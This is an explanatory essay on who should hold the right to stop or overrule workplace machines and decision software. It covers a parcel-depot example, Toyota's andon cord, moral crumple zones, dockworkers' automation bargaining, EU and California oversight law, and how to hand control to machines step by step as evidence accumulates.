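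Suppose the parcel depot promotes an operator to supervisor of three robot arms. Each arm handles 900 parcels an hour and sets aside 2% of them for the supervisor, who therefore gets 54 exceptions an hour. If each exception takes a minute, the supervisor has six minutes an hour to spare. If the installer then speeds up the belts by 10%, the exceptions take more than 59 minutes of every hour. The supervisor still has formal authority over every exception, but no longer has time to look into a difficult one or find out why the same fault keeps coming back.

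A job title is therefore a poor guide to how much control a worker has gained. A better test is whether the supervisor can slow the belt, call in a second person or leave an exception until later without missing a target. If only the installer or the software can change the speed, the promotion may bring better pay and less lifting, but the supervisor still has to work at the machine's pace.

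## Who should hold the right to stop or overrule the machine?

A supervisor who spends 59 minutes of every hour on exceptions can't be the only person allowed to stop the arm. The depot could give that right to the operator, the shift supervisor, the remote specialist or the site's management. It could also split the rights, so that one person stops the arm, another works out what went wrong and a third decides when to restart it.

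### Four candidates

| Candidate | What they know best | How soon they can act | What may bias them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | How the parcels and the arm look, sound and smell | Seconds | A throughput bonus, or a wish to avoid heavy lifting |
| Shift supervisor | Staffing, the other cells and lorry times | Minutes | Getting the lorries out on time |
| Remote specialist | Software logs, and faults at other depots | Seconds or minutes, depending on the queue | The supplier's record for keeping arms running |
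| Management | Costs, contracts and customers' complaints | Hours or days | Budget targets |

The operator is the obvious person to stop the arm. Suppose the gripper may be crushing one parcel in ten, and each crushed parcel costs €20. At 900 parcels an hour, a real fault costs €30 a minute, while a stopped arm costs perhaps €6 a minute in delays. The operator should stop the arm if there is at least a 20% chance that the fault is real. If the operator has to wait five minutes for the supervisor's permission, a real fault costs €150. A five-minute stop costs €30, so the depot would break even with four false alarms for every real fault.

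Diagnosis takes more knowledge than the operator has. The specialist can see from the logs that the pump has been working harder since noon, and that no other depot has the same trouble. But only the operator can see that the parcels are damp. The specialist should lead the diagnosis, but should have to ask the operator first.

The decision to restart is the most exposed to pressure. The supervisor wants the lorries to leave, and the specialist's employer may earn a bonus for keeping the arm running. Neither should be able to restart the arm alone. The depot could require the operator to confirm that nobody is inside the fence, the specialist to confirm that the fault is fixed, and the supervisor to release the cell. That would be too slow for ordinary jams. If the arm jams ten times a shift and the procedure takes four minutes each time, the depot loses 40 minutes, or 8% of the shift. Operators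 could clear ordinary jams and restart the arm themselves, and the depot could keep the full procedure for repeated faults and anything that might injure someone.

Who can overrule a decision should depend on how much the change would affect. An operator can send one parcel to a different cage, but the supervisor and the specialist should agree on any new routing rule. Management is too far away to judge single cases, but it sets the belt speed and the number of staff, which determine whether anyone else has time to stop or overrule the machine.

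### What happens when a Toyota worker pulls the cord

Toyota's car plants divide these rights between workers and team leaders in a system called *andon*, after a Japanese word for a lantern. A worker who finds a defect or falls behind pulls a cord. A board lights up with the workstation's number, and the team leader, who looks after a handful of workers, comes over while the line keeps moving. If they solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation, the leader cancels the call. Otherwise, that section of the line stops, and a small stock of cars between sections lets the others carry on for a while. The leader can call in more senior people and maintenance staff, and the team later looks for the cause to prevent the fault from recurring.

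A worker doesn't need permission to stop the line, because once the worker pulls a cord, the line stops unless the leader cancels the call in time. *Toyota Motor Manufacturing, U.S.A., Inc.* (1992), Mishina's Harvard Business School case on Toyota's Kentucky plant, reports that a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line.

Workers make so many calls only if they aren't penalized for calling. Suppose the parcel operator loses €2 of throughput bonus for each stop and earns €3 for catching a real fault. Stopping the arm then pays only when the operator is at least 67% sure of a fault, although the depot would want a stop at 20%. The operator will keep quiet when their confidence is between those two levels. Managers will see fewer stops and may conclude that the arm has become more reliable. A supervisor who sighs at every false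 alarm can have the same effect as the lost bonus. Without any penalty, operators will sometimes raise false alarms, but a call that someone can cancel within a minute does little harm.

Toyota tried its methods on an American workforce in 1984, when it reopened a closed General Motors plant in Fremont, California, as a joint venture called NUMMI. The union and many of the workers were the same as before. *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990) reports that NUMMI needed 19 hours to assemble a car, compared with 31 at GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, and had about 45 defects per 100 cars, about a third of Framingham's rate. These figures can't isolate the effect of the cord, because NUMMI also reorganised work into teams, retrained people in Japan and promised to avoid layoffs, which made it safer to admit to a problem.

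GM then tried to copy NUMMI at its plant in Van Nuys, near Los Angeles, and failed. According to *NUMMI* (2010), an episode of the radio programme This American Life, many workers and managers at Van Nuys resisted the changes, and the rest of GM wasn't organised to fix the faults that workers found in parts and designs. GM closed the plant in 1992. Giving workers a cord to stop the line is of little use if nobody responds when they pull it.

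The parcel depot could easily make the same mistake. If it fits a call button to every cell but has the overloaded supervisor answer the calls, operators will soon stop pressing the button. It would do better to promise a response within two minutes, and it has to employ enough people to keep that promise. While the operator waits, the arm should put doubtful parcels on the holding shelf, and it should stop automatically if nobody arrives.

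### When the override mainly catches the blame

A firm may give a worker the right to override a machine but leave them unable to use it. After an accident, that right makes it look as if the worker was in control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a worker to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

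One of Elish's cases is the Three Mile Island accident, in which operators shut off water the reactor needed. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in a critical tank, and managers had let a recurring blockage go on for weeks. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The crew misunderstood what was happening, and all 228 people on board died. The French investigators listed the design of the aircraft's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish also points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly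 if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be found to have failed.

A self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software had failed to recognise her properly, and the car's own automatic braking was switched off while Uber's system drove. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

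These operators did make mistakes, which Elish doesn't deny. The Uber driver, for example, was looking down before the crash. But Elish argues that the public, and sometimes the authorities, blame the last person to touch the controls and overlook those who designed the screen, chose the staffing or postponed the repair. Three well-known accidents can't show how often this happens, and Elish studied public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Operators don't always get the blame, either. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the software. The technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the public heard about it.

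Offices are now creating similar roles. According to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level software engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI. That can work if the senior engineers have time to read the changes. An operator in the parcel depot would not have time to review every decision, because the arm makes 7,200 routing decisions in an eight-hour shift and studying each one for 20 seconds would take 40 hours.

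The depot should hold the operator responsible for a misrouted parcel only if the operator could see the address, had time to compare it with the cage number, knew how to correct it and could stop the belt without losing pay. If any of these conditions was missing, the responsibility belongs to whoever controlled it. Management is responsible for the belt speed, and the supplier for a screen that hides the address. An operator who had all four and ignored an obvious error is still to blame, because operators would have little reason to check parcels if the depot excused every mistake.

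### Do workers want the final say?

Some people are glad to let a machine organise their work. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues asked 24 people to build a Lego model with a robot and a human assistant. The robot could only fetch kits of parts, while the people could fetch and build. Each participant worked under three arrangements, in varying order.

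| Who assigned the tasks | Time to assign them | Time to finish the model |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 315 seconds | 582 seconds |
| The participant chose their own, the robot assigned the rest | 108 seconds | 564 seconds |
| The robot | 30 seconds | 520 seconds |

In Gombolay and colleagues' study, participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned all the tasks, and least willing when they had to do all the assigning themselves. The researchers had expected people to prefer the middle arrangement. One participant called planning for three workers "a headache". Another disagreed and found something "soul-sucking" about taking the thinking away from workers.

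The participants were students and young professionals who spent 90 minutes on the experiment and had no job at stake. They had to assign the tasks with pen and paper under time pressure, so they may have been rejecting the paperwork more than the authority. The robot also decided the order of the tasks in every arrangement. No arrangement let participants change a plan the robot had made, although several suggested this.

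*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people are more willing to use a model when they can change its predictions. In the study, 288 people predicted how 20 school students had ranked in a mathematics test, on a scale of 100. Participants could rely on their own judgement or on a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 places on average, and they earned more for accurate predictions. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to ten places and 73% when they could overrule ten of the 20.

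A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how far people could adjust the model's predictions. Among those who couldn't change the predictions, 47% chose to use the model, compared with 71% of those who could adjust them by up to ten or five places and 68% of those who could adjust them by up to two. People who could adjust the predictions were more accurate on average, because more of them used the model. Those allowed to move a prediction by up to ten places moved it by only five on average.

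Resistance to algorithms isn't universal. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people preferred algorithmic to human judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues note that the aversion mainly appears after people have seen an algorithm make mistakes. Depot operators see the arm's mistakes every day, so that finding probably applies to them. But predicting test scores doesn't involve colleagues, heavy boxes or fear of redundancy, and what made people choose the model may not keep them content for years.

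Together, the two experiments suggest that software should draw up the plan and people should be able to change it. But if an adjustment of two places out of 100 is enough to win people over, a depot could gain operators' acceptance by giving them a dial that hardly affects anything, while keeping almost all the control. It might then use the dial as a reason to blame the operators when something went wrong. Allowing small adjustments is a good way to get people to use an accurate forecast, but a firm shouldn't hold them responsible for the result on that basis.

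### Why some workplaces give workers more control

Workers and employers also bargain over control, which the depot example has so far ignored. *Coevolution of Job Automation Risk and Workplace Governance* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2022) explains why similar firms may settle into very different arrangements.

In the model, firms offer either simple, repetitive jobs or varied ones, and workers decide whether to pay the cost of setting up a union or works council. Simple jobs are easy to monitor, so workers make an effort because they fear dismissal. In varied jobs the firm can't see shirking, and workers make an effort only if they have representatives who can commit them to that effort in exchange for better work. Simple jobs are also easier to automate. The table gives an example calculated from the model's formulas, with the firm's payoff first and the worker's second.

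| | No representation | Representation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple jobs | 1 and 0.68 | 1 and 0.58 |
| Varied jobs | −1 and 1 | 3 and 1.22 |

(The worker's wage is 1, the firm earns 5 per unit of effort, losing the job would cost the worker 0.4, committed effort is worth 0.8 per unit to the worker, and organising costs 0.1.)

The firm and its workers both do best with varied jobs and representation, but they can get stuck with neither. A firm's payoff drops from 1 to −1 if it offers varied jobs and workers don't organise, and workers who organise in simple jobs end up worse off than if they hadn't. In this example, a firm will offer varied jobs only if it expects at least half of workers to organise. The example assumes that unrepresented workers in varied jobs make no effort at all, which is extreme, since many people work hard at interesting jobs without a union.

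Belloc and colleagues compared the model with surveys of workers in 30 European countries in 2010 and 2015. They estimated the automation risk of each person's job from the tasks it involved. Workers with a union, works council or similar body had jobs with a 2.2% lower automation risk, after allowing for occupation, industry, country, education and other differences. These workers were also 3.5 percentage points less likely to have a high-risk job, and the difference was larger among less educated workers.

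The surveys can't show that representation caused the difference. Workers in varied jobs may be more likely to organise, as the model predicts. The measure of risk also counts people as safer if they can apply their own ideas and influence important decisions, so part of the result may be that represented workers have more say, which is still relevant to who controls the machine. The result doesn't mean that represented workers have fewer machines. Belloc and colleagues point out that Norway and Sweden, where representation is widespread, began using robots early, while employers and unions there were experimenting with more varied jobs.

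### The dockworkers' contract

American dockworkers have bargained over automation. In October 2024, members of the International Longshoremen's Association closed the container ports of the US East and Gulf Coasts for three days. The union and the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance, signed a new agreement in March 2025. Their *Master Contract* runs until September 2030 and raises the top basic wage from $39 to $63 an hour.

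The union had begun by rejecting even semi-automation, according to The Maritime Executive. It settled for less. The contract forbids fully automated terminals and equipment, which Supply Chain Dive reports it defines as "devoid of human interaction". The previous contract had a similar ban, as S&P Global (2023) reported. FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval* describes how other technology gets approved:

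- The employer must discuss it with the union locally and demonstrate it for 30 days, and both sides must consent. Approval at one terminal doesn't carry over to another, even in the same port.
- If they can't agree, the dispute goes to binding arbitration.
- The technology may not reduce staffing or hours.
- Each yard crane needs at least one union worker, who may work remotely if they oversee the whole handling process. Nobody may operate the cranes that unload ships by remote control.
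- An employer that breaks the contract may have to pay $10,000 a day.

Under mutual consent, employers can no longer decide alone. This is a gain for the union but not a veto, because the arbitrator has the final say. In the Canadian firms that Dixon studied, by contrast, the choice of technology moved up to owners and headquarters as the firms adopted robots.

The rule of one worker per crane doesn't guarantee that the worker controls the crane. At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, cranes make part of each movement unaided, and operators handle several cranes by video. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that the new jobs there will involve maintaining the cranes instead of operating them, and the terminal will still need fewer people than a conventional one.

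Employers argue that such rules hold back ports that already lag behind Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore, according to Fortune (2025). The staffing rule can be expensive. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes. If each ran for 4,800 hours a year with one worker at the top hourly rate of $54 that took effect in October 2026, basic wages would come to $9.3 million a year. If one person could safely supervise four cranes, wages would fall to $2.3 million. If a system would save a terminal $20,000 a day, a 30-day demonstration would cost the terminal $600,000 in lost savings, and an operator with five terminals has to repeat the process at each.

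The union argues that employers would otherwise save money at workers' expense. Its president showed members a video that attributed the loss of some 600 jobs at Los Angeles and Long Beach to automation. West Coast dockworkers have a different union and a weaker position, because their contract, as quoted by the employers' association PMA, forbids the union to interfere with labour-saving devices. Lisa Kresge, who studies labour and technology at the University of California, Berkeley, told Fortune (2024) that unions object less to technology itself than to how employers deploy it and "who is paying the cost". A demonstration can also help the employer, because yard workers may spot faults that the supplier missed.

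The daily penalty may be too small to protect the union's say. An employer whose new system saves $20,000 a day would still gain $10,000 a day after paying the $10,000 penalty, unless the arbitrator also ordered it to switch the system off. Consent to a new machine also doesn't settle who may stop it on an ordinary night shift. If the parcel depot's workers negotiated a similar agreement, it would also need to cover the belt speed, the two-minute response to a call and the operator's right to stop the arm without losing pay.

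## What does the law require?

A contract like the dockworkers' binds only the employers and workers it covers. For everyone else, the law sets the minimum, and it is much firmer about machines than about software that makes decisions about workers. Safety law has long required a way to stop a dangerous machine. The rules on decision-making software are newer, and most of them don't apply yet.

| Rule | What it covers | Status on 5 December 2026 |
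|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Directive (2006) | Design of machines | Applies until January 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Design of machines, including ones that learn | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and robot cells | Published, voluntary |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions made solely by software | Has applied since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Human oversight of high-risk AI | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for employment systems |
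| EU Platform Work Directive | Work organised through apps | Deadline passed on 2 December; most countries missed it |
| California SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal | Signed, applies from 1 July 2027 |

### Rules for machines

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, lists what manufacturers must build into a machine before they sell it in the EU. Most machines need an emergency stop that works in every operating mode, and the manufacturer may not use it as a substitute for fences and other safeguards. Each workstation also needs its own stop control. If a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop controls. After a stop, someone must restart the machine deliberately, unless it runs automatically and can restart without danger.

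The regulation also covers machines that change their own behaviour after sale. The manufacturer must assess the hazards of any change it intends the machine to make, and must keep the machine within a defined task and space. The machine must be designed so that neither it nor its operators can change settings in a way that creates a danger, and so that people can always correct it to keep it safe. Software that performs safety functions must record the data behind its safety decisions, and these records must be available for a year. The records are only for showing the authorities that the machine complies, so the regulation doesn't entitle an injured worker to see them.

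Driverless mobile robots, such as those that move carts around a warehouse, need a supervisory function where relevant. The function must alert a remote supervisor to dangerous situations and give a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing. The supervisor may use it only to stop the robot, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while they can see the robot and its working area, directly or by camera. The robot must not be able to run when the function is off. The regulation doesn't limit how many robots one person may supervise.

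Designers must also reduce operators' fatigue and stress, partly by avoiding work paced by the machine and monitoring that requires long concentration. The supervisor who spends 59 minutes of every hour on exceptions works under these conditions. But the duty falls on the manufacturer, and a depot that later runs the belt at its maximum permitted speed doesn't clearly break it.

A depot can become the legal manufacturer if it builds a cell for its own use or makes a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that creates enough new danger to require new safeguards. The *Ixxat whitepaper Machinery Regulation* from HMS Networks, which supplies industrial networking equipment, warns that this can happen when an employer adds a new type of machine to an existing line.

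The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work separately requires employers to assess risks and train workers. Employers may not penalise someone for leaving a dangerous area when the danger is serious, imminent and unavoidable. Workers must also be able to act against serious and imminent danger when they can't reach a superior, and are protected if they do so without negligence. This comes close to a general stop right, but it doesn't cover errors that endanger no one, such as misrouted parcels.

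ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots, and its 2025 revision was the first since 2011. Part 1 requires robot makers to provide specified safety functions and show that these are reliable enough. Part 2 requires the firms that build robots into working cells to assess the whole cell, including the gripper and the load, and check that its safeguards work. The revision added cybersecurity requirements and absorbed earlier guidance on robots that share space with people. It uses the word "collaborative" to describe a use of a robot rather than the robot itself, because an arm that can safely carry envelopes beside people may be dangerous when it carries knives.

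The standard doesn't impose legal duties by itself, although a customer can require it in a contract. A machine that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the Machinery Regulation only if the EU has listed the standard for that purpose. In the US, OSHA has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general rules that require employers to guard machines, cut and lock off power before servicing, and keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards.

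### When the sorting arm injures someone

Suppose the arm stops because of a jam, the operator goes inside the fence to clear it, and the arm restarts and breaks the operator's wrist. Responsibility depends mainly on why the arm moved. If the supplier sold the arm before 20 January 2027, its design is governed by the 2006 directive, which also requires an emergency stop and safe restarting.

| What investigators find | Who has probably broken a rule |
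|---|---|
| The arm could restart with the gate open | The supplier that designed the cell |
| The depot disabled the switch on the gate | The depot, as employer |
| The depot raised the arm's speed and had to redesign the safeguards | The depot, possibly as the new legal manufacturer |
| Nobody taught the operator to lock off the power | The depot, as employer |
| The supplier's update let the arm move outside its permitted space | The supplier |

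Compensation falls under separate laws. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software as well as hardware and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, which could give the operator access to records that the Machinery Regulation reserves for the authorities. In the US, workers' compensation usually prevents an injured worker from suing the employer, but not from suing the robot's maker.

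The AI Act will add less to this case than its drafters planned. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) exempted machinery from most of the Act's direct duties. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety interests in standard-setting, the change was contentious for a long time and came at short notice. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks, notes that the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes.

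The list of provisions to carry over includes Article 14, on designing AI so that people can oversee it, but not Article 26, which requires employers to give the overseer training and authority. Robot makers will therefore have to make oversight possible, but the AI rules won't require a depot to appoint anyone able to oversee the robots. The depot will still have its ordinary safety duties.

### Rules for decisions about workers

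The AI Act classes software as high-risk if an employer uses it to decide on terms of employment, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or traits, or to evaluate their performance. Article 14 then applies to the provider, the company that develops the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse any output, and stop the system safely.

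Article 26 applies to the deployer, here the employer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the system performs. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*.

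These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It also confirmed a large exemption for systems put on the market before the new date. The duties don't apply to these systems, even to copies sold later, until their design changes significantly. For example, a depot could buy scheduling software in 2028 without the duties applying, if the same software was on the market before the new date and its design hasn't changed significantly.

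Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

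Employers can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a token reviewer. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had dismissed drivers by automated decision, because the human involvement was little more than symbolic. The EU's Court of Justice ruled the same year that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

The Platform Work Directive is more specific, but it covers only work organised through digital platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo. A person must make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker. Workers can ask for a human review of significant decisions, and the platform has two weeks to reply. The people who oversee the system must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Neither the AI Act nor California's new law explicitly gives overseers this protection.

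EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft by late November. The Commission can take late countries to court, but until a country passes its own law, workers there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company.

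The European Parliament asked the Commission in December 2025 to propose rules on algorithmic management for all workers. The Commission has also consulted unions and employers on a Quality Jobs Act that could cover the subject. Neither step has yet produced a law.

California has gone further than other US states. Its No Robo Bosses Act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer must notify the employee in writing. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or didn't primarily rely on the system. National Law Review's *California’s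 ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* predicts litigation over "primarily", which the law doesn't define.

Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader version in 2025, objecting that it imposed notices on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). Two narrower California laws take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. One bans AI surveillance tools that infer workers' emotions, with an exception for safety, and the other requires employers to disclose when automation causes a mass layoff. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 requires employers to disclose their use of AI in employment decisions, but doesn't ban decisions made by an algorithm alone. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* reports that a handful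 of other states are preparing laws like California's.

### When the schedule cuts a worker's hours

Suppose the depot's scheduling software rates a worker as slow and cuts their week from 40 hours to 28. At €15 an hour, the worker loses €180 a week.

In the EU, the worker's best argument today is Article 22. The depot might reply that the cut isn't significant enough, but that would be hard to argue when the cut is 30% of someone's pay. It might also argue that a manager approved the schedule. The worker would then need to show that the approval was a formality, for instance by showing that the manager approved every schedule within seconds. Even if the worker wins, the depot may have a person reconsider the cut and reach the same decision.

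The AI Act won't help until December 2027, and it won't help then if the software is exempt. The Platform Work Directive probably won't help either. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* calls the directive's definition of a platform broad, but organising individuals' work has to be an essential part of the service that customers request. A courier who gets jobs through an app would have a much stronger claim than an employee of the depot.

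In California, the result will depend on why the software cut the hours. If the cut was a penalty for slow work, the worker could argue that it was disciplinary. The new law wouldn't apply if the software cut the hours because it forecast fewer parcels. The vetoed version would have covered scheduling, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*. The worker also couldn't sue under the new law, because only the state's labour commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it. The bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that legislators removed an earlier provision that would have let workers sue.

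### Is required oversight real?

A manager who reviews schedules needs competence, time and authority. The AI Act explicitly requires competence and authority, but not time, which a court would have to read into "necessary support". If the software proposes 400 changes a week and the manager has two hours to review them, each gets 18 seconds, which isn't enough to find out why a worker was slow. If the depot sends the manager only the 20 largest cuts, each gets six minutes. The manager also needs to see the reasons for the rating and be free to restore the hours, and that authority is mostly formal if restoring them means missing a staffing target.

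California's law also lets reviewers corroborate a decision with the same data the software used. If a faulty scanner made a worker look slow, rereading the scanner's records will seem to confirm the rating. Asking a supervisor or checking the scanner would be a better test, but the law doesn't require either.

Critics argue that such rules can be worse than useless. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies require. The policies then make flawed software look acceptable and move responsibility away from those who chose it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an online essay, similarly objects that the EU relies on oversight in Article 14 without evidence that it works. Reviewers tend to stop checking reliable machines and to get blamed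 when they miss something, which supports this criticism.

Supporters reply that a legal duty gives someone the job of making oversight work. *Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian telecoms regulator RTR, explains that the AI Act divides that job between provider and employer. The provider is at fault if a manager can't reverse a schedule because the screen has no function for it, and the employer is at fault if the function exists but the manager isn't allowed to use it. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a Commission forum, argues that Article 14 requires asking whether the person could meaningfully have intervened in the particular case, which is a matter of design as well as record-keeping.

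The reply is convincing for rules that require a usable override, but weaker for rules that a signature can satisfy. An inspector can test an override before anyone is harmed by giving the manager a schedule with a known mistake and seeing whether the manager can find and reverse it in the time normally available. The depot's approval records can't show this, because if the manager approved all 400 changes, the software may have been right every time or the manager may not have looked.

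Penalties also affect whether employers comply. California's civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes $50 of a manager's time, skipping it is cheaper whenever the chance of being caught is below 10%, unless the employer also fears a court order, punitive damages or legal fees. Fines under the AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, but they can't apply to breaches of the oversight duties for employment systems before December 2027.

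## How should control pass to the machine as it improves?

The law requires human oversight of some decisions, but it mostly leaves employers to judge when a machine has become good enough to need less oversight. It is safer for a firm to hand over control in steps it can undo than to decide once that the machine is reliable enough to have the final say. The firm doesn't know how reliable the machine is, and that reliability changes with the software and the work.

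### Five steps

| Step | What the machine does | Evidence that should permit it | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Proposes a cage, and the operator decides | Its choices are at least as accurate as operators' in a trial where operators can't see them | Operators make more mistakes with the advice than without it |
| Approval | Acts once the operator agrees | Operators seldom change its proposals, and checks show that their changes seldom help | Approvals come faster than anyone could read a label |
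| Veto | Acts unless the operator objects in time | Operators catch planted errors within the time allowed | Operators miss planted errors, or the belt speeds up |
| Sampled review | Acts, and people check a random sample afterwards | Its error rate is below a set limit, and people can still put late-discovered errors right | The sample exceeds the limit, a new kind of error appears, or the software changes |
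| Acting alone within limits | Decides listed kinds of case without routine review | A long record of sampled review that includes busy periods and unusual parcels | One severe error, or any work outside the limits |

The parcel cell should probably skip the veto, because four seconds is too short for an operator to read a label and object. A veto suits slower decisions, such as next week's rota, which a manager could have until Friday to reject. Different parcels can also be at different steps. The arm might sort boxes with clean labels on its own while every drum of solvent still needs approval.

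In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) distinguish an AI system's authority (which decisions it may make) from its autonomy (how independently it makes them). A depot gives the arm more authority by adding solvent drums to its work, and more autonomy by no longer asking operators to approve its choices. If the depot makes both changes in the same week and errors rise, it won't know which one to reverse. Trumpler and colleagues also tested a continuous autonomy score in a simulated supply chain. More autonomy helped the firms furthest from the customer but harmed those closest to the customer, so success in one part of a business is weak evidence for handing over control in another.

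Reversing a step also requires people who can still do the work, so a depot that dismisses its reviewers on the day it relaxes review cannot reverse that step.

### How many clean trials are enough?

If a machine fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, a firm can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the firm needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, it needs about 47,000 trials in all.

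The arm sorts 30,000 parcels in just over four shifts, but checking whether each one was sorted correctly takes 167 hours at 20 seconds a parcel. If the reviewers notice only half of the failures, 30,000 trials with no observed failures show only that the failure rate is below 2 in 10,000.

A good machine can easily fail such a test. One that fails once in 20,000 parcels, half the rate the depot allows, has only a 22% chance of handling 30,000 without a failure. If a manager restarts the test after each failure, even a machine that isn't good enough will eventually pass, so the depot should fix the length of the test in advance and count every failure.

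Rare, serious failures take much longer to rule out. A single cell would need more than 4,000 shifts to show that the arm crushes fewer than one parcel in 10 million. A supplier with 200 similar cells could collect that evidence in 21 shifts, which is a good reason to pool records. Even pooling isn't always enough. Aviation regulators aim for catastrophic system failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, but a new design can't accumulate the three billion failure-free hours needed to show this, so they also have to rely on design analysis, component tests and backup systems.

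These calculations treat every trial as independent. Suppose the 30,000 parcels come from 100 suppliers, and the software reads either all of a supplier's labels correctly or none of them. The depot then has 100 independent trials, not 30,000, and can only conclude that the software fails on fewer than 3% of suppliers. A new supplier, a dirty camera or a software update also makes the old record less relevant. The depot can test updated software on stored images before using it, but this only covers conditions the depot has already encountered.

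### Why a supervisor may never learn which is better

Firms often expect supervisors to learn from experience how far to trust a machine. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) show in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* that this can fail even if the supervisor has no prejudice against machines. In their model, a supervisor receives a machine's advice and decides whether to act, for example by ordering a biopsy. The supervisor finds out whether the machine was right only after acting, so if no biopsy is done, the advice is never checked.

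Suppose the depot sets aside suspicious boxes, and one in five of them is damaged. A machine recommends which ones to open, but an operator also looks at the boxes and makes the decision. The machine is one of two types, and the operator doesn't know which.

| | Damaged boxes it would open | Sound boxes it would open |
|---|---|---|
| Better machine | 90% | 10% |
| Operator alone | 85% | 15% |
| Worse machine | 80% | 20% |

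Suppose the machine is the better one and the operator has come to trust it. Out of 1,000 boxes, the operator opens only the 260 it recommends and finds 180 damaged and 80 sound. The better machine is only slightly more likely than the worse one to spot a damaged box, but it is half as likely to raise a false alarm. Each false alarm therefore counts against the machine about six times as strongly as each correct alarm counts in its favour, and the 80 false alarms outweigh the 180 correct ones. The 720 sound boxes it left alone should also count in its favour, but the operator doesn't know they were sound because nobody opened them.

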